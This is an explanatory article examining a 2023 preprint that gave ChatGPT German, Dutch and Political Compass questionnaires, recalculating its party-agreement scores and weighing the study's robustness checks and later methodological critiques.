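# Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte's 2023 study of ChatGPT's political orientation

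## What did the study test, and with what tools?

In December 2022, Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte gave ChatGPT well-known German and Dutch election questionnaires. Its answers came closest to those of the green party in each country. On the Political Compass test, a general questionnaire not tied to any one country, its answers fell on the economic left and the socially permissive side.

Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte (2023), in *The political ideology of conversational AI*, summed this up as a "pro-environmental, left-libertarian" orientation. "Libertarian" here means permissive on social questions such as abortion, rather than supportive of free markets, which is its US sense. Jochen Hartmann works at the Technical University of Munich, and Jasper Schwenzow and Maximilian Witte work at the University of Hamburg, all three in business schools. They posted their paper on 5 January 2023, 36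 days after the US company OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

### ChatGPT and its training

ChatGPT is a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue any text it receives. When it launched ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) said it had built the chatbot from a model in its GPT-3.5 series that finished training in early 2022. People the company calls AI trainers wrote example conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate those conversations.

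OpenAI then used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Trainers ranked several alternative answers to the same message by quality. OpenAI used these rankings to build a separate "reward model", which predicts how highly people would rate an answer. It then adjusted ChatGPT towards answers that the reward model scored well, and repeated the process several times.

Hartmann and colleagues write in their appendix that ChatGPT itself ranked the candidate answers. But OpenAI says that people ranked them, and Hartmann and colleagues say the same in their discussion section. The error doesn't affect the results, but it matters to anyone trying to find the source of a political lean, since the human raters are one possible source.

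OpenAI also warned that ChatGPT's answer could change if a prompt was slightly reworded or entered again. A single answer to a single political statement is therefore weak evidence, so the researchers repeated most of their tests under altered conditions.

### The three questionnaires

Two of the questionnaires are voting advice applications, online tools that compare a voter's answers on policy statements with the parties' answers and rank the parties by how closely they agree with the voter.

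The Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb) produces Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, and young people write its statements. According to Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf, about 10 to 25 of them, some voting for the first time, work through the election manifestos with political scientists, journalists and educators. They draft around 100 statements and cut these to about 80, which the parties then answer. According to *In use millions of times*, by the tool's design agency, 3pc, political scientists check the parties' answers and send back any that look inconsistent. The final 38 statements are chosen at a second workshop, with preference given to important topics on which the parties disagree. For the 2021 federal election, some 30 people took part in the editorial process, and only the parties supplied the positions and the reasons for them, according to bpb's *Wahl-O-Mat geht online* (2021).

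A user can agree, disagree, choose "neutral" or skip each statement, and can afterwards mark some statements to count double (bpb, *Wie funktioniert der Wahl-O-Mat?*). The scoring grid in bpb's *Rechenmodell* (2022) gives two points when the user and party chose the same answer, one point when exactly one of them chose "neutral", and none when they took opposite sides. Skipped statements are left out of the sum. The agreement score is the total points as a share of the maximum.

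The Dutch StemWijzer is the older tool. Its maker, ProDemos, worked with bpb to develop the Wahl-O-Mat in 2002, and counted 7.8 million StemWijzer users at the 2021 general election, close to 60% of the electorate. Parties are involved earlier than in the Wahl-O-Mat. For municipal editions, ProDemos holds a workshop with all participating parties to settle the topics, reads their manifestos and drafts about sixty statements. *Handreiking deelname stemwijzers*, a guide from the Dutch Christian democratic party CDA, describes much the same procedure with about fifty drafts. The 2021 general election edition had 30 statements, and the parties again supplied their own positions. Users could choose "agree", "disagree" or "neither", which Hartmann and colleagues treated as "neutral".

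The Political Compass test dates from 2001 and does not include parties' answers for comparison. It has 62 propositions and places the respondent on two axes, an economic one from left to right and a social one from libertarian to authoritarian. Respondents can strongly agree, agree, disagree or strongly disagree with each proposition. Someone who has no view, or who thinks both sides have a point, still has to agree or disagree.

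In the answers that Hartmann and colleagues print for the two party questionnaires, ChatGPT chose "neutral" on 13 of the 38 German statements and 11 of the 30 Dutch ones, more than a third in all. Its answers on cannabis show how much the choice of questionnaire can matter. ChatGPT was neutral on the German statement about allowing controlled sales, and it disagreed with the Dutch statement about legalising the purchase and sale of soft drugs by coffee shops. On the Political Compass test, it agreed that possession for personal use should not be a crime. These answers do not contradict each other, because the three statements propose different things, but someone who saw only the last would have called the model permissive on drugs.

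The party questionnaires allow a comparison with political parties, which a general ideology test does not. On the Political Compass test, the scoring defines what counts as "left". The Wahl-O-Mat compares the model's answers with those that parties gave before an election on concrete proposals, such as a higher tax on air traffic. The party questionnaires also let the researchers look at the vote shares of the parties closest to the model. The German Greens won 14.8% in 2021 and the Dutch GroenLinks 5.2%.

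The makers of the Wahl-O-Mat choose statements that divide the parties, so a high agreement score reflects agreement on selected disputes, not on politics in general. Some statements are also tied to a particular date, such as a German one calling for a minimum wage of at least 12 euros "in 2022 at the latest", which ChatGPT answered in December of that year. bpb's president, Thomas Krüger, stresses that the tool does not recommend how to vote, so Hartmann and colleagues go further than its makers do when they write that ChatGPT "would have voted most likely for the Greens".

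They also compared ChatGPT with only some of the parties. The 2021 Wahl-O-Mat covered 39, according to Ddorf-Aktuell's *Düsseldorf* (2021), a local news report. The study uses the six that sat in the German parliament before or after the election. For the Netherlands, it uses the eight that won at least 5% of the vote, a threshold GroenLinks only just met. We can't tell from the published scores whether a smaller party would have matched ChatGPT's answers even better.

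### The design

The study consists of three experiments, one for each questionnaire. The researchers pre-registered all three, meaning that they filed a time-stamped public record of their plan before collecting the data. This guards against running many analyses and reporting the one that came out best. They say the plan included the variations in prompting and the 5% rule for Dutch parties. They also introduce the Political Compass result with the words "as pre-registered", which suggests that they had predicted its direction. They list three registration numbers, 115526, 116784 and 116927, but give 116784 for both the German and the Dutch experiment, and elsewhere assign 115526 to the German one. This is most likely a slip, since there are three numbers for three experiments.

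The researchers entered the statements in ChatGPT's public chat window, in the order a human user would see them. With each statement, they used a forced-choice prompt, which instructed ChatGPT to answer only with one of the listed options. For the party questionnaires, the options were agree, disagree and neutral. The researchers left out the Wahl-O-Mat's option to skip a statement, so ChatGPT could not exclude a topic from its score. For the Political Compass test, they listed that test's four answers.

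ChatGPT did not keep to the instruction and usually went on to justify its choice. Its answers to the 68 German and Dutch statements averaged 81 words. Hartmann and colleagues went beyond the registered plan to analyze these longer answers. They ran two text-analysis programs on them, which rated the answers as highly analytical and low in emotion. They also asked paid online workers whether a person or a computer had written each answer, and the workers chose a person in 68.5% of their ratings.

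Hartmann and colleagues do not say outright which language they used for the prompts. They report that their findings hold across English, German, Dutch and Spanish, which implies that they entered the party questionnaires in the original German and Dutch. Their printed English versions come from the translation program DeepL and contain errors. One reads "Germany is said to leave the European Union", where the German means that Germany *should* leave. Another has the exit from coal power "to be preferred", where the original wording means "brought forward". These errors affect only the appendix if the prompts were in German, but if they were in English, ChatGPT answered some statements that no party had answered.

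In the abstract, the researchers report "630 political statements", but this figure counts prompts, including repeats of the same statement. They ran the Wahl-O-Mat and the Political Compass test six times each, once as the main run and five times as robustness checks. Four of the checks changed one feature, and one changed nothing. They ran the Dutch questionnaire once.

| Questionnaire | Distinct statements | Runs | Prompts |
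|---|---|---|---|
| Wahl-O-Mat | 38 | 6 | 228 |
| StemWijzer | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Political Compass test | 62 | 6 | 372 |
| Total | 130 | | 630 |

The study's 630 prompts cover 130 distinct statements. Five in six of the German and Political Compass prompts reuse statements from the main run, so the 630 prompts are weaker evidence than 630 separate political questions would be. Still, 130 statements is a fair number for a project of a few weeks, and repeating a test is good practice with a model whose answers vary. The Dutch test was run only once.

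### The debate before the paper

ChatGPT's politics had been a public topic almost since its release. On 5 December 2022 David Rozado, a researcher in New Zealand, posted the results of several online political tests he had given ChatGPT. Two days later UnHerd (2022), a British magazine, reported that one of the tests had classed its answers as "establishment liberal". Rozado (2022), in *Where Does ChatGPT Fall on the Political Compass?*, then reported the results of four tests in the US magazine *Reason*: the Political Compass test, the Political Spectrum Quiz, the World's Smallest Political Quiz and a typology quiz from the Pew Research Center. All four placed ChatGPT on the left. Its answers were against the death penalty and for abortion, immigration, environmental regulation and higher taxes on the rich.

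Rozado complained partly about ChatGPT's candour, because it claimed to be neutral and to be providing factual information when asked directly. He argued that a public chatbot should be accurate about facts and should "probably strive for political neutrality" on most questions of value, where people hold a wide range of lawful opinions.

Others interpreted the same evidence differently or found that ChatGPT's answers varied. *What are the politics of ChatGPT?* (2022), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reported Rozado's result but put more emphasis on what it called a "pro-Western" outlook. Rob Lownie, who wrote the UnHerd piece, entered one of Rozado's test statements, "The freer the market, the freer the people". ChatGPT answered "Strongly disagree" and gave a justification, whereas Rozado had got "Disagree".

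Later in December Rozado repeated his four tests and found that some results had moved towards the centre. His newsletter, as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT has left-wing bias*, reported this shift on three of the tests. His later journal article, *The Political Biases of ChatGPT*, reports it on two, comparing the 30 November and 15 December versions. For the article, published on 2 March 2023, he gave ChatGPT 15 tests, nearly all on the 9 January version. Fourteen placed it on the left and one, the Nolan Test, in the centre. The January version refused some of the Pew questions, so he used answers from December for that quiz.

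Hartmann and colleagues do not say which version of ChatGPT they used, but their screenshots date from 15 to 21 December, around when Rozado saw the answers shift. The version they tested still leaned left on their questionnaires, but their results cannot show whether an earlier version would have leaned further left.

The Political Compass experiment partly replicated a result that Rozado had already made public, although the paper does not cite him among its 55 references. The study added a comparison with real parties in two countries, a preregistered plan, and systematic variations in the prompts. Rozado also pushed ChatGPT to take a stance, often by adding "please choose one of the following" to the question, so comparing the two sets of results cannot show how that pressure affected the answers. Rozado (2023), in *Responses of ChatGPT to 15 political orientation tests*, released the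 questions and answers for anyone to download, while Hartmann and colleagues offer their conversation records on request.

### Publication status

The paper is a preprint, posted online without waiting for peer review. The public record lists one version, dated 5 January 2023, and no journal reference. In March 2023, Hartmann and colleagues added it to the University of Hamburg's repository under the document type "Other". In August, TUM's *Artificial intelligence has an opinion* (2023) still called it a working paper and quoted Hartmann as saying that the project was "not yet finished". By then, a background paper for the German parliament had already cited it.

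## How did ChatGPT's answers become a political position?

On the Wahl-O-Mat, ChatGPT's agreement score was highest with the Greens, at 72.4%. Die Linke, the most left-wing party in parliament, came second with 67.1%, and the Social Democrats (SPD) third with 64.5%. The free-market FDP and the conservative CDU/CSU both had 55.3%, and the far-right AfD had 38.2%. ChatGPT agreed with 20 of the 38 statements, disagreed with 5 and was neutral on 13.

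### The German scores

Halved, the points in bpb's scoring grid are 1 for the same answer, ½ for answers one step apart (one of them "neutral") and 0 for opposite answers. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, a later test of other language models, write this rule as a formula. With "agree" as 1, "neutral" as ½ and "disagree" as 0, it becomes:

agreement score = (1/N) × Σ (1 − |a − b|)

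Here a is ChatGPT's answer to a statement, b is the party's answer, and N is the number of statements.

Hartmann and colleagues print all the answers in their appendix, so anyone can check the scores. ChatGPT and the Greens gave the same answer 21 times, were one step apart 13 times and gave opposite answers 4 times. That makes 21 + 6.5 + 0 = 27.5 points out of 38, or 72.4%. The same method reproduces the other five published scores. The last column below shows the scores recalculated without the 13 statements on which ChatGPT was neutral.

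| Party | Same | One step apart | Opposite | Points | Agreement score | Without neutral answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | 21 | 13 | 4 | 27.5 | 72.4% | 82% |
| Die Linke | 19 | 13 | 6 | 25.5 | 67.1% | 74% |
| SPD | 18 | 13 | 7 | 24.5 | 64.5% | 72% |
| FDP | 11 | 20 | 7 | 21 | 55.3% | 56% |
| CDU/CSU | 12 | 18 | 8 | 21 | 55.3% | 54% |
| AfD | 8 | 13 | 17 | 14.5 | 38.2% | 30% |

A neutral answer earns every party at least half a point, so it narrows the percentage gaps between parties. ChatGPT's 13 neutral answers gave each party between 6.5 and 7.5 points and hardly affected the ranking. Counting only the 25 statements where ChatGPT took a side widens the gap between the Greens and the AfD from 34 to 52 percentage points.

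The Greens led Die Linke by only two points, and little of that lead had to do with the environment. The two parties gave the same answer to 31 of the 38 statements, so the lead came from the other seven. A full point came from a statement that the state should go on collecting church tax, which ChatGPT and the Greens agreed with and Die Linke did not. The Greens gained another half point each on the CO2 price, tax benefits for childless married couples and the "debt brake", Germany's constitutional limit on government borrowing. They lost half a point on the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline, and the last two statements made no difference. If ChatGPT had opposed the church tax, the two parties would have tied.

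The gap between the three left-leaning parties and the other three is wider. The SPD, the lowest of the left-leaning parties, is 3.5 points ahead of the FDP and the CDU/CSU.

Hartmann and colleagues also tested whether agreement differed across the six parties and found a significant difference (χ² = 14.91, p = .011). Running the test on the "Same" column above gives exactly this χ² value, so they evidently counted only identical answers here and not the half points. The test compares the six parties as a group, so it does not show that the Greens differ from Die Linke. The p-value is also only a rough guide, because the test treats the 228 comparisons (38 statements times six parties) as independent, although each of ChatGPT's answers is used six times.

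### The Dutch scores

In the Netherlands, GroenLinks came first with 47%, followed by the Socialist Party (SP) and the Labour Party (PvdA) with 40% each. These scores are much lower than the German ones, mostly because of the scoring rule. The StemWijzer counts only exact matches, as the CDA explains in its guide for local branches. If a voter chooses "agree" and a party chooses "neither", the party gets no points.

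ChatGPT and GroenLinks matched on 14 of the 30 statements, which gives the 47%. They were one step apart on another 10, so their score under the German rule would have been 19 out of 30, or 63%. Under the Dutch rule, the German Greens would have scored 21 out of 38, or 55%. Applying either rule to both countries puts the Dutch score about nine percentage points below the German one, instead of 25.

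ChatGPT matched parties less often under the Dutch rule because it often stayed neutral. It answered "neither" on 11 of the 30 statements, and GroenLinks gave the same answer on only one of those. The eight parties in the study chose "neither" in only 10 of their 240 answers. The CDA tells its branches to choose "agree" or "disagree" almost always, because "neither" was the answer voters chose least on all 30 statements in 2021.

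Hartmann and colleagues give only the top three Dutch scores in their text. The figures below are a recount from the answers in their appendix, using both rules.

| Party | Exact matches (of 30) | Points under the German rule |
|---|---|---|
| GroenLinks | 14 (47%) | 19 (63%) |
| SP | 12 (40%) | 17.5 (58%) |
| PvdA | 11 (37%) | 16.5 (55%) |
| PVV | 10 (33%) | 15 (50%) |
| D66 | 9 (30%) | 15 (50%) |
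| CDA | 8 (27%) | 13.5 (45%) |
| FvD | 7 (23%) | 12.5 (42%) |
| VVD | 6 (20%) | 12 (40%) |

The appendix table gives the PvdA 11 matches, but the published 40% implies 12. The counts for GroenLinks and the SP agree with their published percentages, so one of the PvdA's printed answers is probably wrong.

The fourth place of the PVV, a right-wing populist party, is more surprising. It finishes just above D66, a social-liberal party that one would expect to be close to a left-libertarian respondent. The PVV leads D66 because it and ChatGPT both answered "neither" on a national health fund and on building houses on farmland. The two parties tie under the German rule. The PVV also agreed with ChatGPT on some economically left-wing proposals, including higher pay for primary school teachers and a 40% share of social housing in new developments.

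Human users' results also depend on the scoring rule. Louwerse and Rosema (2014), in *The design effects of voting advice applications*, recalculated the advice for real StemWijzer users with other matching methods and found that a majority would have received different advice. ChatGPT's top match is less sensitive to the method, since GroenLinks leads under both rules here, but the order further down is less reliable.

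Rosema and Louwerse (2016), in *Response Scales in Voting Advice Applications*, recommend that such tools show a ranked list instead of stressing one "best match". They also point out that some people use a middle option for a neutral position and others for having no opinion. ChatGPT's neutral answers have the same ambiguity. The Wahl-O-Mat scores them as halfway between the two sides, whereas the StemWijzer treats "neither" as a separate answer that matches only itself.

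### The comparison with voters

Hartmann and colleagues wanted to know how far ChatGPT was from the German electorate. An agreement score is not a vote share, so they converted one into the other by dividing each party's score by the sum of all six:

p(i) = A_i / Σ A_j

For Die Linke this gives 67.1 / 352.8, or 19.0%. According to the Federal Returning Officer's *2021 Bundestag Election* (2021), the party won 4.9% of the second votes, which determine how many seats a party gets. The six parties together won 91.3%, and scaling that total to 100% raises Die Linke's share to 5.4%. The gap is 13.7 percentage points, the largest in favour of any party. The researchers cite this gap, and smaller ones for the Greens and the FDP, to support their description of ChatGPT as pro-environmental and left-libertarian.

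Most of this gap comes from the formula. If ChatGPT had agreed equally with all six parties, each would have received one sixth, or 16.7%, which would already put Die Linke 11.3 points above its election result. ChatGPT's actual answers add only 2.4 points.

| Party | Share from the formula | Election share, scaled | Reported gap | Gap with equal agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die Linke | 19.0% | 5.4% | +13.7 | +11.3 |
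| SPD | 18.3% | 28.1% | −9.9 | −11.5 |
| Greens | 20.5% | 16.2% | +4.3 | +0.5 |
| FDP | 15.7% | 12.6% | +3.1 | +4.1 |
| CDU/CSU | 15.7% | 26.4% | −10.7 | −9.7 |
| AfD | 10.8% | 11.3% | −0.5 | +5.4 |

ChatGPT's answers slightly lowered the FDP's share, even though that share is 3.1 points above the party's election result. Equal agreement with every party would have put it 4.1 points above.

The formula gives odd results even for a conservative who copied all 38 of the CDU/CSU's answers. This voter would get a share of only 28.6% for the CDU/CSU, and 7.9% for Die Linke. By the paper's reasoning, they would favour Die Linke 2.5 points more than the German public does.

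The formula turns agreement into votes, but people can agree with a party on most statements and still never vote for it. Because the parties' positions overlap, even a party that the respondent would reject gets a fair score. Exler and colleagues found something similar when they converted agreement scores into seats in the German parliament, which came out more evenly divided than the real one. They suggest that real voters also respond to social influences and vote strategically, but much of the evenness would appear even if voters did neither.

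The Dutch comparison has the same flaw. Hartmann and colleagues put ChatGPT 11.5 points above the election result for GroenLinks, 8.2 for the PvdA and 7.8 for the SP. If ChatGPT agreed equally with all eight parties, the formula would give each one 12.5%. GroenLinks won 5.2% of the vote, or about 6.6% after scaling, so about half of its gap comes from the formula.

If the baseline is equal agreement with every party instead of the election result, the German Greens' share of ChatGPT's agreement is 3.9 points above it, Die Linke's is 2.4 above and the SPD's is 1.6 above. The FDP's and the CDU/CSU's are each 1.0 point below it, and the AfD's is 5.8 below. The answers still lean left, but the largest deviation is away from the AfD, not towards Die Linke.

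The party closest to ChatGPT won only 14.8% of the German vote. But even the largest party, the SPD, won only 25.7%, so whichever party a respondent was closest to, most voters had not chosen it.

### The answers behind the labels

Most of ChatGPT's answers on the environment fit the label "pro-environmental." Seven of the German statements deal directly with the environment, and ChatGPT's answers matched the Greens' on five. Those five answers favored a higher tax on air traffic, an earlier exit from coal power, a steeper rise in the CO2 price, more support for organic than for conventional farming, and continued support for wind energy. ChatGPT was neutral on allowing new cars with combustion engines in the long term.

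But ChatGPT's answer was against a general speed limit on motorways, one of the best-known green demands in Germany. This answer matched the positions of the FDP, the CDU/CSU and the AfD, and differed from those of all three left-leaning parties.

The five "green" answers differ in how well they show which party ChatGPT resembles. Only the AfD wanted to end support for wind energy, so ChatGPT's answer on that issue does little to show which of the other parties it resembles. Its answer on the CO2 price is better evidence, because only the Greens, among the six parties, agreed with the steeper rise.

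In the Dutch test, ChatGPT supported an extra tax on short-haul flights and opposed both a new nuclear power plant and a ban on new restrictions for farms. GroenLinks gave the same answers. ChatGPT was neutral on a meat tax and on charging motorists per mile. Across the two countries, eight of its twelve answers were green, three were neutral and one went against the green position.

Besides the speed limit, ChatGPT gave the opposite answer from the German Greens on three statements. It answered in favor of abolishing the solidarity surcharge, a supplement to income tax. It also agreed that only victims of political persecution should receive asylum, and that companies should decide whether employees may work from home. The CDU/CSU and the AfD gave the same answers as ChatGPT on all four statements.

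ChatGPT's answer on asylum is less clear than it looks because the paper's English translation leaves out the word "weiterhin". The Wahl-O-Mat's German statement says that asylum should *continue* to be granted only to the politically persecuted. Agreeing with it means keeping what the statement presents as the existing rule, while the English version sounds like a demand for a stricter one. The SPD also agreed with the statement.

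ChatGPT leaned left on economic regulation and social protection. Its answers favoured tighter limits on rent increases, a minimum wage of 12 euros and compulsory state pension insurance for everyone in work. It was less left-wing on public finances. Its answers favoured keeping the debt brake and abolishing the surcharge, and it was neutral on a wealth tax, which all three left-leaning parties supported.

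The "libertarian" part of the label has weaker support, at least in the Dutch answers. In the German test, ChatGPT's answers supported allowing dual citizenship and headscarves for civil servants at work. In the Dutch test, its answers opposed legal sales of soft drugs and help with suicide for people who consider their lives complete, and favored fewer chances to replace prison with community service. GroenLinks took the more permissive side on all three issues. One permissive Dutch answer was that people should always be able to choose whether to wear a face mask, but the only party that agreed was the far-right FvD.

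### The party maps

Hartmann and colleagues also drew a map for each country that shows ChatGPT among the parties. They used principal component analysis, a method that reduces many measurements to a few. Each German party's answers form a row of 38 numbers, one per statement. The first axis is the combination of statements on which the rows differ most, and the second is the combination that captures as much as possible of the remaining difference. Parties that answer alike should end up close together.

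On the German map, ChatGPT lies between the Greens, Die Linke and the FDP. On the Dutch map, it is closest to GroenLinks, the PvdA and the SP. The researchers interpret its closeness to the FDP as a sign of a left-libertarian position. They suggest that ChatGPT looks less liberal in the Netherlands because liberalism is stronger in Dutch politics.

The maps use the same answers as the agreement scores, so they are not independent evidence. They also lose information, because two axes cannot show all the differences between seven sets of answers. ChatGPT's agreement score is nine percentage points higher with the SPD than with the FDP, yet the researchers name the FDP and not the SPD among its neighbours on the German map. The scores are the better guide here because they use all 38 statements.

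Another problem is that the researchers included ChatGPT when they calculated the maps, as one of seven rows for Germany and one of nine for the Netherlands, so its answers helped determine the axes on which they then placed it. Calculating the axes from the parties alone and adding ChatGPT afterwards would have shown where it stands among the existing parties. It is unclear how much its position would have changed.

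### The Political Compass result

The Political Compass test placed ChatGPT in the left-libertarian quarter of its chart. ChatGPT disagreed, for instance, that "the rich are too highly taxed". This placement supports the "libertarian" half of the label better than the Dutch answers do.

The Political Compass result is harder to check because Hartmann and colleagues print ChatGPT's answers to the two party questionnaires but not to the test's 62 propositions. The test's lack of a neutral option may also have affected the result. ChatGPT was neutral on a wealth tax on the Wahl-O-Mat, but when it had to choose a side on a related Political Compass proposition, it chose the left.

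### The text analysis and the poem

The analysis of ChatGPT's longer answers measured their style, not their political direction, so a right-wing chatbot could have produced the same results. Only about 1% of the words were first-person pronouns such as "I", which the researchers say makes ChatGPT's reasoning seem objective. The average score for "clout", or language that suggests status and leadership, was 43.3 out of 100 when ChatGPT took a side and 20.2 when it was neutral. These features may affect how persuasive the answers are.

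One figure in the appendix has the wrong label. It is given as the number of years of education a reader needs to understand the answers, but 35.4 years is impossible. The number is probably a Flesch reading-ease score, where 35 means a difficult text.

Finally, Hartmann and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a short poem about the climate, without telling it to take a position. The poem mentioned heat waves, wildfires and hurricanes and called for action. They call the example anecdotal but take it as a sign that ChatGPT's "green ideology" extends beyond the questionnaires.

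The poem is weak evidence that ChatGPT brings politics into requests that do not ask for it. In everyday use "the climate" often means climate change, and a warning about its effects does not distinguish the Greens from most other parties. Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte also show only one poem. Poems about taxes, policing or immigration would have been a better test.

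## Do the robustness checks support the finding?

In all five German robustness checks, the Greens had the highest agreement score or shared it with Die Linke. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that their finding does not depend on the wording of the prompts. The checks support a lean towards the three left-leaning parties, but they are weaker evidence that the Greens rank first.

### The five checks

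For the exact repeat, the researchers entered the same prompts in the same order. In the other four checks, they reversed the order of the statements, added "please respond" and "thank you", negated the statements, or translated the prompts into Spanish. They ran each check once.

| Run | Greens | Die Linke | SPD | FDP | CDU/CSU | AfD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main run | 72.4% | 67.1% | 64.5% | 55.3% | 55.3% | 38.2% |
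| Exact repeat | 65.8% | 63.2% | 57.9% | 51.3% | 56.6% | 44.7% |
| Reverse order | 71.1% | 71.1% | 60.5% | 51.3% | 51.3% | 36.8% |
| Politer wording | 78.9% | 73.7% | 65.8% | 51.3% | 48.7% | 31.6% |
| Negation | 75.0% | 75.0% | 64.5% | 47.4% | 47.4% | 38.2% |
| Spanish | 71.1% | 71.1% | 65.8% | 51.3% | 56.6% | 39.5% |

In the exact repeat, which used the same prompts, the Greens' score fell from 72.4% to 65.8%, and their lead over the CDU/CSU shrank from 17 percentage points to 9. A drop that large means ChatGPT changed its answer to at least three of the 38 statements. The SPD finished only half a match ahead of the CDU/CSU.

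This makes the other checks hard to interpret. With politer wording, the Greens' score rose to 78.9%, the highest of the six runs, but the exact repeat differed from the main run by at least as much. The polite phrases may have affected the answers, but with one run per condition, we can't tell such an effect from chance.

The reverse-order check is useful because a chatbot's answer can depend on what came earlier in the conversation. Weber, Rutinowski and colleagues (2024), in *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?*, found that the order in which they gave ChatGPT the tests affected its answers. When the statements were reversed, ChatGPT's agreement with the Greens fell only slightly, but Die Linke tied with them.

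Hartmann and colleagues write that the two parties tied twice, under reverse order and negation, but their table shows a third tie, in the Spanish run. Only the Spanish runs put the same statements to ChatGPT in a second language, so the claim that the findings hold across four languages has little direct evidence behind it.

Averaged over all six runs, the Greens score 72.4% and Die Linke 70.2%, a difference worth less than one statement. The split between left and right is more reliable, because the Greens, Die Linke and the SPD finished ahead of the other three parties in every run, and the AfD always came last.

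### A tendency to agree

ChatGPT agreed with 20 of the German statements and disagreed with only 5, so it might have tended to agree with statements whatever their content. Survey researchers call this acquiescence. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate that the effect is around 10% in surveys of people.

Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements, could produce a left-wing result on the Wahl-O-Mat because the SPD and the Greens agreed with more of its statements than the other parties did. The appendix lists the parties' positions, so it is possible to calculate how a respondent who always gave the same answer would score. The fourth row below shows the average result for a respondent who gave each answer as often as ChatGPT did (20 "agree", 13 "neutral" and 5 "disagree") but assigned the answers to statements at random.

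| Answers | Greens | Die Linke | SPD | FDP | CDU/CSU | AfD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always agree | 63.2% | 52.6% | 65.8% | 56.6% | 48.7% | 50.0% |
| Always disagree | 36.8% | 47.4% | 34.2% | 43.4% | 51.3% | 50.0% |
| Always neutral | 52.6% | 52.6% | 50.0% | 61.8% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| ChatGPT's mix at random | 56.1% | 51.9% | 56.2% | 56.6% | 53.5% | 50.9% |
| ChatGPT's actual answers | 72.4% | 67.1% | 64.5% | 55.3% | 55.3% | 38.2% |

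Someone who agreed with every statement would score slightly higher with the SPD than ChatGPT did, so ChatGPT's score with that party is poor evidence of a political lean. Its score with Die Linke is much harder to explain by constant agreement, which would score 53% compared with ChatGPT's 67%. The random mix scores between 51% and 57% with all six parties, with the FDP narrowly in front. ChatGPT scored about 15 percentage points above that mix with the Greens and Die Linke and about 13 below it with the AfD, so the content of the statements must have affected its answers.

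The table also shows that a chatbot that avoided every political question by answering "neutral" would look centre-right on this questionnaire. It would score about 62% with both the FDP and the CDU/CSU, because each of them chose "neutral" on nine statements. None of the other four parties did so more than twice.

The negation check tests for acquiescence more directly. If the original statement is that governments *should* penalise businesses that mislead the public, the negated version is that they *should not*. A respondent who answers based on the content should switch from "agree" to "disagree", while one who agrees regardless of content will agree with both.

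Hartmann and colleagues do not say how they scored the negated answers. Presumably they reversed them, so that agreeing with "should not" counted as disagreeing with "should". If so, constant agreement would have produced the scores in the "always disagree" row, 37% for the Greens and 47% for Die Linke. Both parties scored 75%, so a tendency to agree cannot fully explain the result.

If the researchers did not reverse the answers, constant agreement would have given Die Linke 53%, still far below 75%. But if ChatGPT had taken proper account of the negation, the Greens would then have scored about 30%. Without reversal, the published score would make sense only if ChatGPT had mostly ignored the negation. That seems less likely than ordinary reversed scoring, but settling it would require the individual answers. A weaker tendency to agree could also have affected some answers without changing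 the ranking.

A total score can stay the same even if many individual answers change. Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, therefore checked each statement separately. They took 239 statements from voting advice applications in seven European countries and added paraphrases, negated versions and versions with the opposite meaning. They swapped the order of the answer options and collected 30 responses to each prompt. They used a statement to judge a model's politics only if the model's stance held up under all these changes. Larger models' stances held up more often, and on the reliable statements these models still agreed more with left-leaning parties. This much stricter test supports the kind of result Hartmann and colleagues reported.

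### Forcing the model to choose

The main methodological criticism comes from Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024). In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, they reviewed 12 papers that had given the Political Compass test to language models, including Hartmann and colleagues' study, the earliest of the 12. Ten of the papers used prompts designed to force a choice. Röttger and colleagues object that if researchers have to force a model to take a side, they cannot treat that side as the model's own position.

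To see how models respond when they aren't forced to choose, the team gave ten models the 62 propositions and the four answer options without telling them to pick one. One version of GPT-3.5 gave a single valid answer, and the other version and both versions of GPT-4 gave none. The team then examined 100 invalid answers from across the ten models, which the test has no way to record. Of these, 95% included a statement that the model could not express an opinion, and 63% presented arguments for both sides.

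Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor found a similar but smaller effect in AI Snake Oil's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* (2023). When they asked openly, GPT-3.5 declined to give an opinion on 33 of the 62 propositions and answered 24 directly. When they made it pick an option, it answered about 80% directly. They object that people rarely ask chatbots multiple-choice questions, so we may learn little about a chatbot's effect on users from its answers to them. They were criticizing a different paper on ChatGPT's politics, but the objection applies to this study too.

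The objection is most serious for the Political Compass experiment, because ChatGPT could answer "neutral" on the party questionnaires and often did. The refusal rates that Röttger and colleagues found also may not apply to the ChatGPT of December 2022, since they tested versions from 2023.

They next kept the forced choice and changed only the question that introduced each proposition, using ten phrasings with nearly the same meaning. Both axes of the test run from −10 to 10, with left and libertarian at the negative ends. GPT-3.5 scored (−1.5, −1.9) when asked how it "perceived" the propositions and (−3.2, −4.4) when told to "state" its opinion. That gap was larger than the one between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's 2020 chart. On 23 of the 62 propositions, GPT-3.5 agreed under some phrasings and disagreed under others. All ten prompts also included the words "or I will lose my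 job", a more unusual form of pressure than any Hartmann and colleagues applied.

In the last experiment, the models had to take a clear stance in free text, for example in a blog post or an answer to a reporter. On 19 propositions, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in multiple choice but mostly disagreed in free text, and it never switched in the other direction. Two-thirds of the changes on economic propositions went from left to right, and 85% of those on social propositions went from authoritarian to libertarian. Free text therefore made GPT-3.5 look less left-wing but more libertarian. The one-way switch also suggests that the answer format affects how readily a model agrees.

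But GPT-3.5 stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten phrasings. ChatGPT did the same in all six runs by Hartmann and colleagues. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge this but note that it appeared "substantially more centrist" on the negated test. This qualifies the finding, because negation had slightly raised the Greens' score on the Wahl-O-Mat. Without the individual compass answers, we can't tell which propositions caused the shift.

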